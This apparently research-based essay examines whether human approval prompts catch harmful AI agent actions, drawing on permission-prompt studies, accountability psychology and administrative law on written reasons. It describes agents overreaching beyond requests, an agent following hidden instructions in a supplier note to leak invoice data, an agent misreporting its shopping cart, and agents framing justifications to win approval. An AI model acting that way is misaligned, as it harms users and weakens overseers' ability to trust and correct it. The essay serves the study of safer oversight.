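Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. These figures do not prove that users are careless, because a perfect approver would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were sound. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they are willing to say no. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and a single command usually leaves less to disagree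 about.

Anthropic therefore tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so F was 0.86. In the example above, an approver with that F would let a harmful action through about every 12 days.

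Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this drop, but so could differences between testers, since those who click fastest reach their fiftieth prompt soonest. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also using the results to support a product that replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Still, the 13.6% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so it is not due to chance in a small sample.

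The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped to 89.6%. The experiment does not show how many safe commands the check or the testers would have refused. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

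Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. A harness that turns repeated approvals into a permanent rule may therefore count inattentive approvals as consent.

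Inattentive approvals could also affect later agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For instance, if developers reward agents for getting approval, the agents could learn to give reasons that people accept, whether or not those reasons help people judge the request.

### Familiar dialogs and unreadable commands

An older field experiment suggests that people are more likely to accept an on-screen request when its form is familiar. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, which most of them had clicked through many times. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made them less likely to accept.

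This fits the script explanation of the copy-machine experiment better than the politeness explanation. Böhme and Köpsell thought that politeness had a small positive effect but that people's habit of accepting familiar-looking dialogs outweighed it. However, a button that presents a decision as voluntary also gives people the relevant information that they can refuse. Agreeing to a tool's terms is also a different decision from approving a deletion. If the habit carries over to such approvals, a justification that appears in the same place on every request could become part of the familiar form, and people might stop reading it even when it contains useful facts.

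In commercial products, most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some show only "Allow this action?" Products offer more informative displays, such as previews of changes and plain-language plans, but generally for file edits and whole plans rather than individual commands.

Zhong and colleagues show how hard a raw command can be to read. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt contained a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and searched the file for both the old word and the new one. The prompt also included an option to stop asking for approval of "sed -i", a command that can edit any file the agent has access to. Short commands can be just as opaque, because approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in that script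 without showing it in the prompt.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). These counts don't measure how often approval fails, because people rarely post about sessions that went well. But they suggest a limit to what better justifications could achieve, since users who have turned off the prompts won't see those justifications.

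### Overreach that users approved

People also approve unwanted actions when the description is clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its task and seven went beyond it. Each prompt described the action in plain, neutral language, including any recipient, data or amount of money involved, and gave no reasons to approve it.

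One group had to approve or reject every action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% (96 of 238) of those that went too far. They were fairly good at telling the two kinds apart (d' of about 1.8) but leaned towards approving (c of about −0.7). Their answers also depended on the action proposed. They approved 88% of requests to call the airport and confirm the flight, but only 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. Few people would be upset by an unrequested call to the airport, and excluding those calls, they approved 32% of the actions that went too far.

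Another group of 35 people first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Their rules blocked 31 of the 245 proposed overreach actions, let 15 through automatically and sent 199 back to them as prompts. They explicitly approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out.

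People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Selection may explain part of the difference, because those who most objected to an action could have ruled it out with "never" and so not seen the prompt. But it cannot explain all of it. Of the 35 people with standing rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of them approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. Even if the other four had been asked and all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had told the assistant to ask first felt it was behaving properly when it did. Yan did not test this, and participants in all groups reported feeling similarly in control.

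### Adding recorded facts

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more information would help approvers find harmful requests that seem safe unless the approver knows what the agent did earlier. In one example, a user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the type of action are permitted, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

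The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action. The second showed the exact details of the command, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the likely result. It repeated the user's restriction word for word, highlighted the relevant events and summed them up in a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It left the user to decide whether this broke the restriction.

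Each person made 12 decisions, six of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960. The d' and c values in the table are calculated from the approval rates using the signal detection formulas.

| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Organised facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
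| Discrimination, d' | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Response bias, c | −0.75 | −0.56 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

With more facts, people were better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones and less inclined to approve requests, neither of which a placebic explanation would cause. The full log was far longer than the short description, yet people approved less often when they had it, so extra text does not always reassure people.

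Harmful approvals fell by 31 points between the simplest interface and the last, which is about five times the standard error if every decision is treated as independent. Decisions by the same person are not independent, but chance would be an unlikely explanation even if that doubled the standard error. It is less certain that the interfaces caused the whole drop, because Hossain and colleagues do not say whether they assigned people to interfaces at random. They also did not preregister the analysis by publicly committing to it before seeing the data.

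The evidence that organising the facts helped is much weaker. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, organising them reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 points compared with the full log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

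The additional facts also had drawbacks. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and people approve them at the rates in the table. People shown the organised facts would refuse about three more harmful requests and about 58 more legitimate ones than people shown the short description. That is worthwhile if the harmful action would leak a customer database, but not if it would create a file in the wrong folder. People also took twice as long to decide, so at the median time, 100 requests would take 55 minutes instead of 27. Few approvers would keep spending that long, particularly if almost every request turned out to be harmless, so the benefit would probably shrink in everyday use.

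The facts in this experiment came from a separate recorder in Hossain and colleagues' design, not from the agent's account of its own work. The recorder logs the commands the agent issues and what they do, and traces which files were used to make others. An agent that misdescribes its work, or that an attacker has taken over, cannot change this record by writing a better explanation. The results therefore support giving approvers independently recorded facts, but they do not show that an agent's own justification would have the same effect.

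A confident summary of an incomplete record could also mislead people. In a separate test without human participants, the researchers' monitoring software recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked enough evidence to judge the other six. Participants in the approval experiment saw only correct summaries, and the researchers say the next step is to test whether people notice wrong ones.

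### When the account comes from the agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied displays that do rely on the agent's account. They ran three 12-person studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first study, one person ordering food believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in the shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

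In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, using different summaries of its work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it was a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the gap may not be due to the format. When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible list of steps, such as opening the official website and looking up the price, can look the same whether or not the agent misread the page.

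The researchers then built an interface that combined the checklist with links to the relevant screenshots and parts of the log. When people in the third study spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with this interface, compared with 271 seconds with the original one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct instead of 35. The averages in the paper imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

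With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain. The plausible range for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. The false confidence probably came from the checklist's green ticks, which appeared beside each requirement that the agent had logged as complete, even if the log was wrong. An approver might have thought that someone had checked the requirement, when the tick only repeated the agent's claim. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

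These participants were judging finished answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about approval gates. Anthropic has come closer to testing the effect of an agent's own reasons, but on an automated check rather than a human approver. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could persuade the check to approve something harmful. One example is "this target is definitely agent-owned", a claim that the agent created what it is trying to delete.

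When Anthropic left the agent's messages and the tool output in the record, the check performed worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what users wanted. The company gives no figures for the drop, and it included both kinds of text at once, so the agent's reasons may not have caused it. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record may be easier to read, as well as leaving less room for the agent's framing. A language model may also respond to such reasons differently from a person.

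No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether people wrongly approve more actions when an agent must justify them. Such an experiment would randomly show the agent's written reason for a pending action to some approvers and not to others, and count approvals of sound and harmful actions separately. Hossain and colleagues varied the recorded facts, and Yan used the same neutral description throughout and left different wordings to future work. The best available evidence therefore comes from experiments on recommendations, which found that explanations can raise acceptance of wrong answers but can also help when they make an error much easier to check.

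A direct test could use the same three groups as the experiments with empty explanations (no reason, an empty reason and a specific reason) and add a fourth that sees recorded facts. To resemble ordinary use, each person should see a harmful request only after a long run of sound ones. With only one harmful request per person, each group would need several hundred people.

The result would probably depend on how attentive the approvers already were. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which left little room for an empty reason to raise approval. With approvers like these, it would be more useful to test whether a specific reason or a recorded fact made more of them refuse.

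## Approvers who must defend their decisions

The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had little to fear from a mistake. They might have read more carefully if they had expected to have to justify their approvals afterwards, an expectation psychologists call accountability.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. It helps mainly when people learn of it before they decide, do not know what their audience thinks, and expect the audience to judge how they decided rather than how things turned out.

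Pre-decisional accountability means knowing beforehand that you will have to justify a decision. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people read the evidence in a murder case. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict remembered more of the evidence and were not swayed by its order. Those who found out only after reading gave too much weight to whatever came first, as did those who never had to justify their verdict. By the time they found out, they had already formed an impression and could not go back and read more carefully.

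An organisation can easily warn its approvers in advance that they will have to defend their decisions. It is harder to hide from them what their audience wants, since most employees know whether their manager would rather have a project finished or delayed.

### Pleasing the audience, anticipating it or resisting it

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who know their audience's views will use the acceptability heuristic, adopting whatever position the audience will accept most easily. They expected people who don't know those views to try to anticipate objections, which would make them more self-critical. They also predicted that people who have already committed themselves will look for reasons why they were right, a response called defensive bolstering.

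The researchers asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers told some of this second group that the other participant was liberal, told some that the participant was conservative, and told the rest nothing about the participant's views. Half of all the people in the study wrote down their thoughts before rating each policy and half afterwards, but everyone knew from the start whether they would have to justify their ratings.

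Coders scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7, where 1 means the writer saw only one side of the issue and 3 means the writer saw at least two. The policy ratings also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, rating first | Policy rating, thoughts first | Policy rating, rating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
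| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Warning people in advance that they would be accountable led to clearly more complex thinking only when they did not know their audience's views and wrote down their thoughts before committing themselves. Their thinking was then nearly 0.9 standard deviations more complex than that of anonymous participants. When people gave their ratings first, the same warning made their thoughts simpler, so a warning alone was not enough.

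By the same logic, if an approval form asks for a comment after the approver has clicked "approve", the approver will probably use the comment to defend that decision. A form that asks for the comment first is more likely to affect the decision. However, the experiment measured how many sides of an issue people considered, not whether they were right, and even the best group averaged only about 2.

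People moved their ratings towards the views of a liberal or conservative audience, but only if they had written down their thoughts first. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the shift to be automatic. The shift shrank but didn't disappear when the analysis controlled for what people had written. "Heuristic" may therefore be the wrong word for it, since people seem to have reasoned their way towards the audience's view. If so, giving approvers more time will not stop them from deciding as their manager would like.

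These shifts may not last. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band" shifts, in which people, deliberately or without noticing, move towards an audience's views and move back once the audience has gone.

### Choices that are easy to justify

People who don't know what their audience prefers can still look for a choice that anyone would find reasonable. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested whether looking for such a choice makes people respond to irrelevant options. He asked 372 students to choose between products, including a six-pack of beer at $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and another at $2.80 with a rating of 75. Neither beer is better on both price and quality.

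Some students also saw a third beer that cost $3.10, had a rating of 75 and was plainly a worse buy than the $2.80 beer. Seeing it didn't help them judge whether the $2.80 beer's extra quality was worth 90 cents more than the $1.90 beer. Others saw a third beer that was plainly worse than the $1.90 one. Half the students believed that their choices were confidential, while the rest believed that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to explain.

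When students' choices were confidential, 67% picked the $2.80 beer if a third beer made it look good, and 57% did if the third beer made its rival look good. When students might have to justify their choices, the figures were 87% and 53%. The irrelevant third beer therefore shifted choices by 10 percentage points in private and by 34 points under accountability. Averaged over beers and cars, accountability increased this shift by about 17 points.

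"It beats that one" is a good defence because it is true and nobody can dispute it. In a follow-up, another 100 students expected such a choice to be easier to justify and to attract less criticism. The manipulation was also mild, as students in the accountable group rated how much they expected to have to justify a choice at only 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 2.2 in the confidential group.

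Simonson predicted that accountability would also push people towards middle options. Students preferred an option more when it was the middle one, but in the main study accountability did not reliably strengthen this preference. A possible reason is that students in the follow-up expected a middle choice to attract less criticism but did not think it would be easier to justify, and some described people who make such choices as "wishy washy".

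An agent can supply the same kind of defence by writing "I will delete the old logs instead of the whole project folder". Deleting the logs is better than deleting the folder, and an approver who expects questions may find the comparison attractive, but it gives no evidence that anyone should delete the logs.

Accountability can also make people take irrelevant facts more seriously. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. The university average was about 3.0. When students knew only the hours, their predictions were 0.62 points away from that average if they expected an interview about their reasoning, and 0.58 points away if they answered confidentially.

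Other students also read details that a separate group had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month. Their predictions were closer to the average, a result known as the dilution effect. The distance fell to 0.32 points for confidential answers and to 0.11 for accountable ones. One participant decided that Robert's cheerfulness meant he was superficial and would therefore get poor grades. A second scenario, about a psychotherapy patient, showed the same pattern.

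When the additional facts were relevant and pointed the same way as the hours, accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others (0.78 points from the average, compared with 0.67), so they were not just being cautious. Accountability made them use more of everything they read, but in Tetlock and Boettger's words it did not make them "more discriminating judges of the usefulness of that information".

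Each of these averages comes from about 20 people. Some participants may also have assumed that the researchers had a reason to mention Robert's tennis, although the instructions said the information might not be useful. Approvers could easily make the same assumption about an agent's justification. If "there is no backup" appears among details about the folder's size, age and location, an approver who feels obliged to consider everything may react less strongly to the one fact that should stop the deletion.

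### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Outcome accountability means answering for results, such as whether an approved action did any harm. Process accountability means answering for how one reached the decision, such as whether one looked for a backup. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. In a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, process accountability produced better-calibrated probability judgments, meaning that the probabilities people stated were closer to how often they were right. One explanation is that outcome accountability is more stressful, because people who answer for results may worry about bad luck, whereas people who answer for their method know they are safe if the method is sound.

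The type of accountability can reverse the conclusion drawn from an experiment. A list of findings published by the US National Academies cites a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw as evidence that accountability makes people put more resources into a failing project. Patil and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that process accountability makes people less likely to do so.

Later tests have narrowed the advantage. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies of judgments based on several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each cue contributes separately to the answer, but not in tasks where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Another study, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither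 judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, reports no effect on either measure.

Many approvals are closer to the harder kind of task. In the example of the invoice data sent to an auditor, an approver who considered the recipient, the file and the user's instruction separately might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

Patil and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the laboratory results apply to workplaces. In most of these experiments, participants did not know what their evaluators regarded as a good procedure, so they had to find one that would stand up to any critic. Employees usually know this from their organisation's rules and customs. Process accountability may then encourage them to follow the accepted procedure even when it is bad. If that procedure is to read the agent's justification and tick a box, an approver can follow it perfectly and still approve every harmful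 action.

*Do the Right Thing* found some evidence of this outside student samples, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement with professional staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Accountability with automated aids

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested accountability in a flight simulation with a fallible automated aid. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid.

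Accountability may have helped by giving people a reason to make an easy check that they already knew how to make. They only had to look at the simulation's gauges, which were always right. This may explain why accountability for overall performance and accuracy worked, even though both are outcomes and process accountability is generally preferred. In Skitka's NASA study of the same kind of task, students thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Approvers rarely have a source as reliable as those gauges to check against.

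Professionals did not respond in the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automated systems. The accountability the researchers imposed had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only by looking back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Imposed accountability may have added little because pilots already answer for their flying at work.

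In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. With so few students, the result is only encouraging.

Telling people that they are responsible is less effective than making them expect questions. In an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system's help, decision makers did not verify more when reminded of their responsibility, but they did when given information about the system's errors. A warning about responsibility only gives approvers a reason to check, while learning how an agent has gone wrong before tells them what to look for.

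### A defence written by the machine

The experiments on easy-to-justify choices suggest that requiring agents to give reasons would make approving easier to defend than refusing, even when the justification is placebic. An approver who is asked "why did you approve this?" can repeat the agent's justification, while one who refuses has to think of their own. This is an inference, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

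A small model shows how it could work. Let p be the chance that a proposal is harmful, A the blame an approver expects for approving a harmful proposal, and R the blame for refusing a sound one. An approver who wants to minimise expected blame will approve when

p < R / (A + R).

Suppose A is 12 and R is 1. The approver then refuses anything with more than about an 8% chance of being harmful. If a written reason halves the blame for a bad approval, because the approver can point to it, the limit rises to 14%. If the written reason also doubles the blame for refusing, the limit rises to 25%. Only the approver's response bias has changed, since the proposals are no safer and the organisation's losses are the same.

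Studies of how laypeople judge doctors give this some support. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults assessed a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. When the AI recommended standard care, they judged the physician more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too.

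A doctor who knew of these results would have a selfish reason to agree with the AI. But both studies measured only the reactions of people judging a decision, and neither tested how decision makers behave or whether the AI's stated reasons made a difference. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla study decision makers in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They propose that managers who answer to outsiders for financial reports may choose between human and algorithmic advice partly based on what they expect those outsiders to value.

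Approvers could also use the agent's reason to pass on responsibility. Green (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied buck-passing, procrastination and leaving the situation as ways to evade a decision with little mental effort. An approver can easily shift responsibility to the agent by saying "The system said the files were unneeded", particularly if nobody else is likely to object on the agent's behalf.

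Any reason will protect an approver if the reviewer only checks that one is on file. But if the reviewer asks what the approver did to verify the reason, a specific one can make the approver's position worse. If the reason was "Sunday's backup holds a copy", the reviewer can ask why the approver did not look at the backup, while "the files are no longer needed" gives the reviewer nothing so definite to ask about. Approvers who think mainly of their own protection might therefore prefer empty reasons to informative ones.

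An experiment could test this inference by giving the agent's reasons to only some approvers and telling half of each group that they will have to defend their decisions. If ready-made reasons serve as defences, they should increase approval of harmful proposals more among approvers who expect to defend themselves. Simonson found this kind of interaction with the irrelevant beer. If accountable approvers instead scrutinise the reasons, the reasons should increase their approval less, or even reduce it.

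### When approvers write their own reasons

The agent's explanation is a less convenient defence if approvers must give their own reasons before they see it. They might write down what the action would change and what they checked. The experiment on political opinions offers some support, because its participants thought in the most complex way when they wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position and could not guess what their audience wanted to hear. An organisation could approximate that kind of audience by having someone from another team, with no interest in the project's deadline, review the decisions.

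Approvers can get around a requirement to defend their decisions by paraphrasing the agent's request, which already implies a reason. Copying is even easier if they see the agent's justification first. Requiring them to name a fact that isn't in the request, such as the date of the last backup, would make it harder to answer without checking, but would help only where such a fact exists and the approver knows where to find it.

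Writing down reasons also takes time. Tetlock and colleagues gave participants five minutes to write their thoughts. At that rate, 40 approvals a day would take more than three hours, and approvers would soon reuse the same sentences. An organisation could require written reasons only for actions that it cannot undo. It could also warn approvers that a reviewer will question them about a few decisions chosen at random. Simonson's students changed their choices even though they thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would ask about them, so questioning a few decisions may be enough to influence all of them. But the students' choices got worse, which is a reason to choose the reviewers' questions carefully.

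## What administrative law learned from requiring reasons

Courts have long questioned public officials the way a reviewer questions an approver by asking "why did you allow this?" Administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, often requires officials to write down their reasons, and judges have decades of experience with officials who complied by writing something empty. Courts have an advantage over someone approving an AI agent's request because they read the reason after the decision, usually with the file to check it against. The approver reads it before deciding and may have nothing else to go on.

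### What a written reason is for

Having to write a reason can improve the decision. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that a conclusion seemed right until they tried to write out the reasoning. With a written reason, the person affected also knows what to dispute. If someone is denied a disability benefit because they "can sit for six hours a day", they can send in a doctor's report that contradicts this. A court that knows why an official acted can check whether the law allowed that reason and the evidence supports it, without deciding the whole case again.

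In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a reason also commits the person who gives it, because it is normally more general than the decision it supports. If a council refuses to license a food stall because the pavement is less than two metres wide, it implies that it will refuse other stalls on pavements that narrow, or explain why they are different. The commitment isn't absolute, but the next applicant can hold the council to it. This is also an argument against requiring reasons everywhere, since a jury that gives no reasons can decide one case without settling how the next should be decided.

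Schauer's argument suggests a quick test for an empty reason, which is to ask what else it would commit its giver to. A council that cites the width of the pavement commits itself on many other applications. "The application does not meet our requirements" doesn't commit it on any others, because the council could write that about any application it wanted to refuse.

### Holding an agency to the reasons it gave

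The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. For most new regulations, it requires the agency to give only a concise general statement of their basis and purpose, but courts have developed much stricter requirements.

Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so its lawyers cannot save a bad decision by offering a better reason once someone sues. This rule is older than the Administrative Procedure Act. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission relied on earlier court decisions that, according to the Supreme Court, did not support its order, and the Court refused to uphold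 the order on other grounds. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) quotes the rule that an agency's grounds must be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained".

The agency itself can still give new reasons for the same decision. The Commission reissued its order against the managers with better reasons, drawn from its own experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) added a requirement about the content of an agency's reasons. The US road safety agency had withdrawn a rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that manufacturers would mostly fit belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court held that this did not explain why the agency had not required airbags. An agency must examine the relevant data, connect the facts it found to its choice, and address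 obvious alternatives. The Court applied this standard again in 2024, when it paused a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not answered a serious objection to it.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. The EU's courts treat a missing or unintelligible reason as a separate defect from a mistaken one, so an institution can satisfy Article 296 and still lose because its reason is wrong.

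Britain has no general duty to give reasons, although many statutes impose one. The leading case on what counts as adequate, *South Bucks District Council v. Porter* (2004), concerned a planning inspector who had let a woman in poor health stay in a mobile home on protected land. The House of Lords, then the highest court, found the inspector's reasons adequate. It held that reasons can be brief if they let readers understand why the inspector decided as he did on the main disputed issues, and that a challenger must also show that inadequate reasons caused them real prejudice. This rule is sensible for busy officials, but it can allow stock phrases when nobody can prove that they caused harm.

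### An adequate reason that seemed contrived

These tests mostly assess whether the stated reason would justify the decision. They don't assess its faithfulness, which is whether it was the official's actual reason. In the *Department of Commerce* case, the stated reason could have justified the decision but wasn't the actual reason for it.

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had predicted that the question would discourage some noncitizens from responding, and had recommended using other agencies' records instead. Ross replied that the records were missing for more than 10% of the population and that the evidence on response rates was too limited to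 settle the matter.

The Supreme Court found this explanation reasonable by five votes to four. A different five-to-four majority found that the explanation seemed contrived and sent the decision back. Chief Justice John Roberts was the only member of both majorities.

Evidence from outside the announcement accounted for the difference between the two findings. After the lawsuit began, Ross filed a second memo admitting that he had considered the question long before the Justice Department asked for it. The challengers then obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of interest in voting rights. A senior aide, who did not know why Ross wanted the question, believed the job was to "find the best rationale". The aide approached two other agencies, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act.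 The Justice Department became interested only after Ross contacted the Attorney General, and its letter of request drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff.

Ross's original memo was specific, dealt with the obvious objections and cited facts a reader could check. It was nothing like a placebic explanation, but someone who read only the memo could not have found the problem.

The ruling is narrow. Courts normally look only at the agency's explanation and the official record. They may investigate what officials were thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". An agency may also have unstated political motives, as long as the stated reason played a part. The Court did not hold that the citizenship question itself was unlawful, so Ross could have tried again with a better explanation. But the forms had to go to the printer, and the government dropped the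 question.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before overturned an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that opponents of any policy could now allege pretext and demand internal documents, leading to "an endless morass of discovery". His worry about the burden is fair, since few disputes justify reading 12,000 pages. But a rule that ignored sincerity altogether would reward whoever was best at finding a rationale afterwards.

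### Standard wording in disability decisions

Most reasons officials give concern one person and get far less attention than a census does. In the United States, administrative law judges employed by the Social Security Administration decide whether people are too ill or injured to work. These decisions often depend on whether the judge believes what a claimant says about pain, which no scan can measure.

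Christine Bjornson had constant, severe headaches after a series of brain and spinal operations, and testified to spending most of the day lying down. An employment expert told the judge that nobody would hire anyone who had to lie down at unpredictable times for at least an hour of the working day. The claim therefore depended on whether Bjornson was telling the truth. The judge found that Bjornson's statements were "not credible to the extent they are inconsistent with" the judge's own assessment of Bjornson's ability to work.

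The agency had drafted that sentence for its judges to insert wherever it was relevant. In *Christine Bjornson v. Michael Astrue* (2012), the appeals judge Richard Posner pointed out that it gets the reasoning backwards. A judge has to decide whether to believe the claimant before assessing how much they can work, so the assessment can't be the reason for disbelieving them. An AI agent's claim that files are "no longer needed" has the same fault.

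Courts had been complaining about such wording for years. In 2010 Posner's court had criticized an earlier version, which said that claimants were "not entirely credible", as "meaningless boilerplate" because it did not show how much weight the judge had given their testimony. In another opinion, Posner noted that denials "routinely state" much the same sentence. A different appeals court had observed in 2004 that the agency used such a paragraph almost regardless of whether it was relevant to the case.

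The government defended the template as an indispensable aid to overworked judges, but when the court asked what the template meant, the government's lawyer admitted to not knowing.

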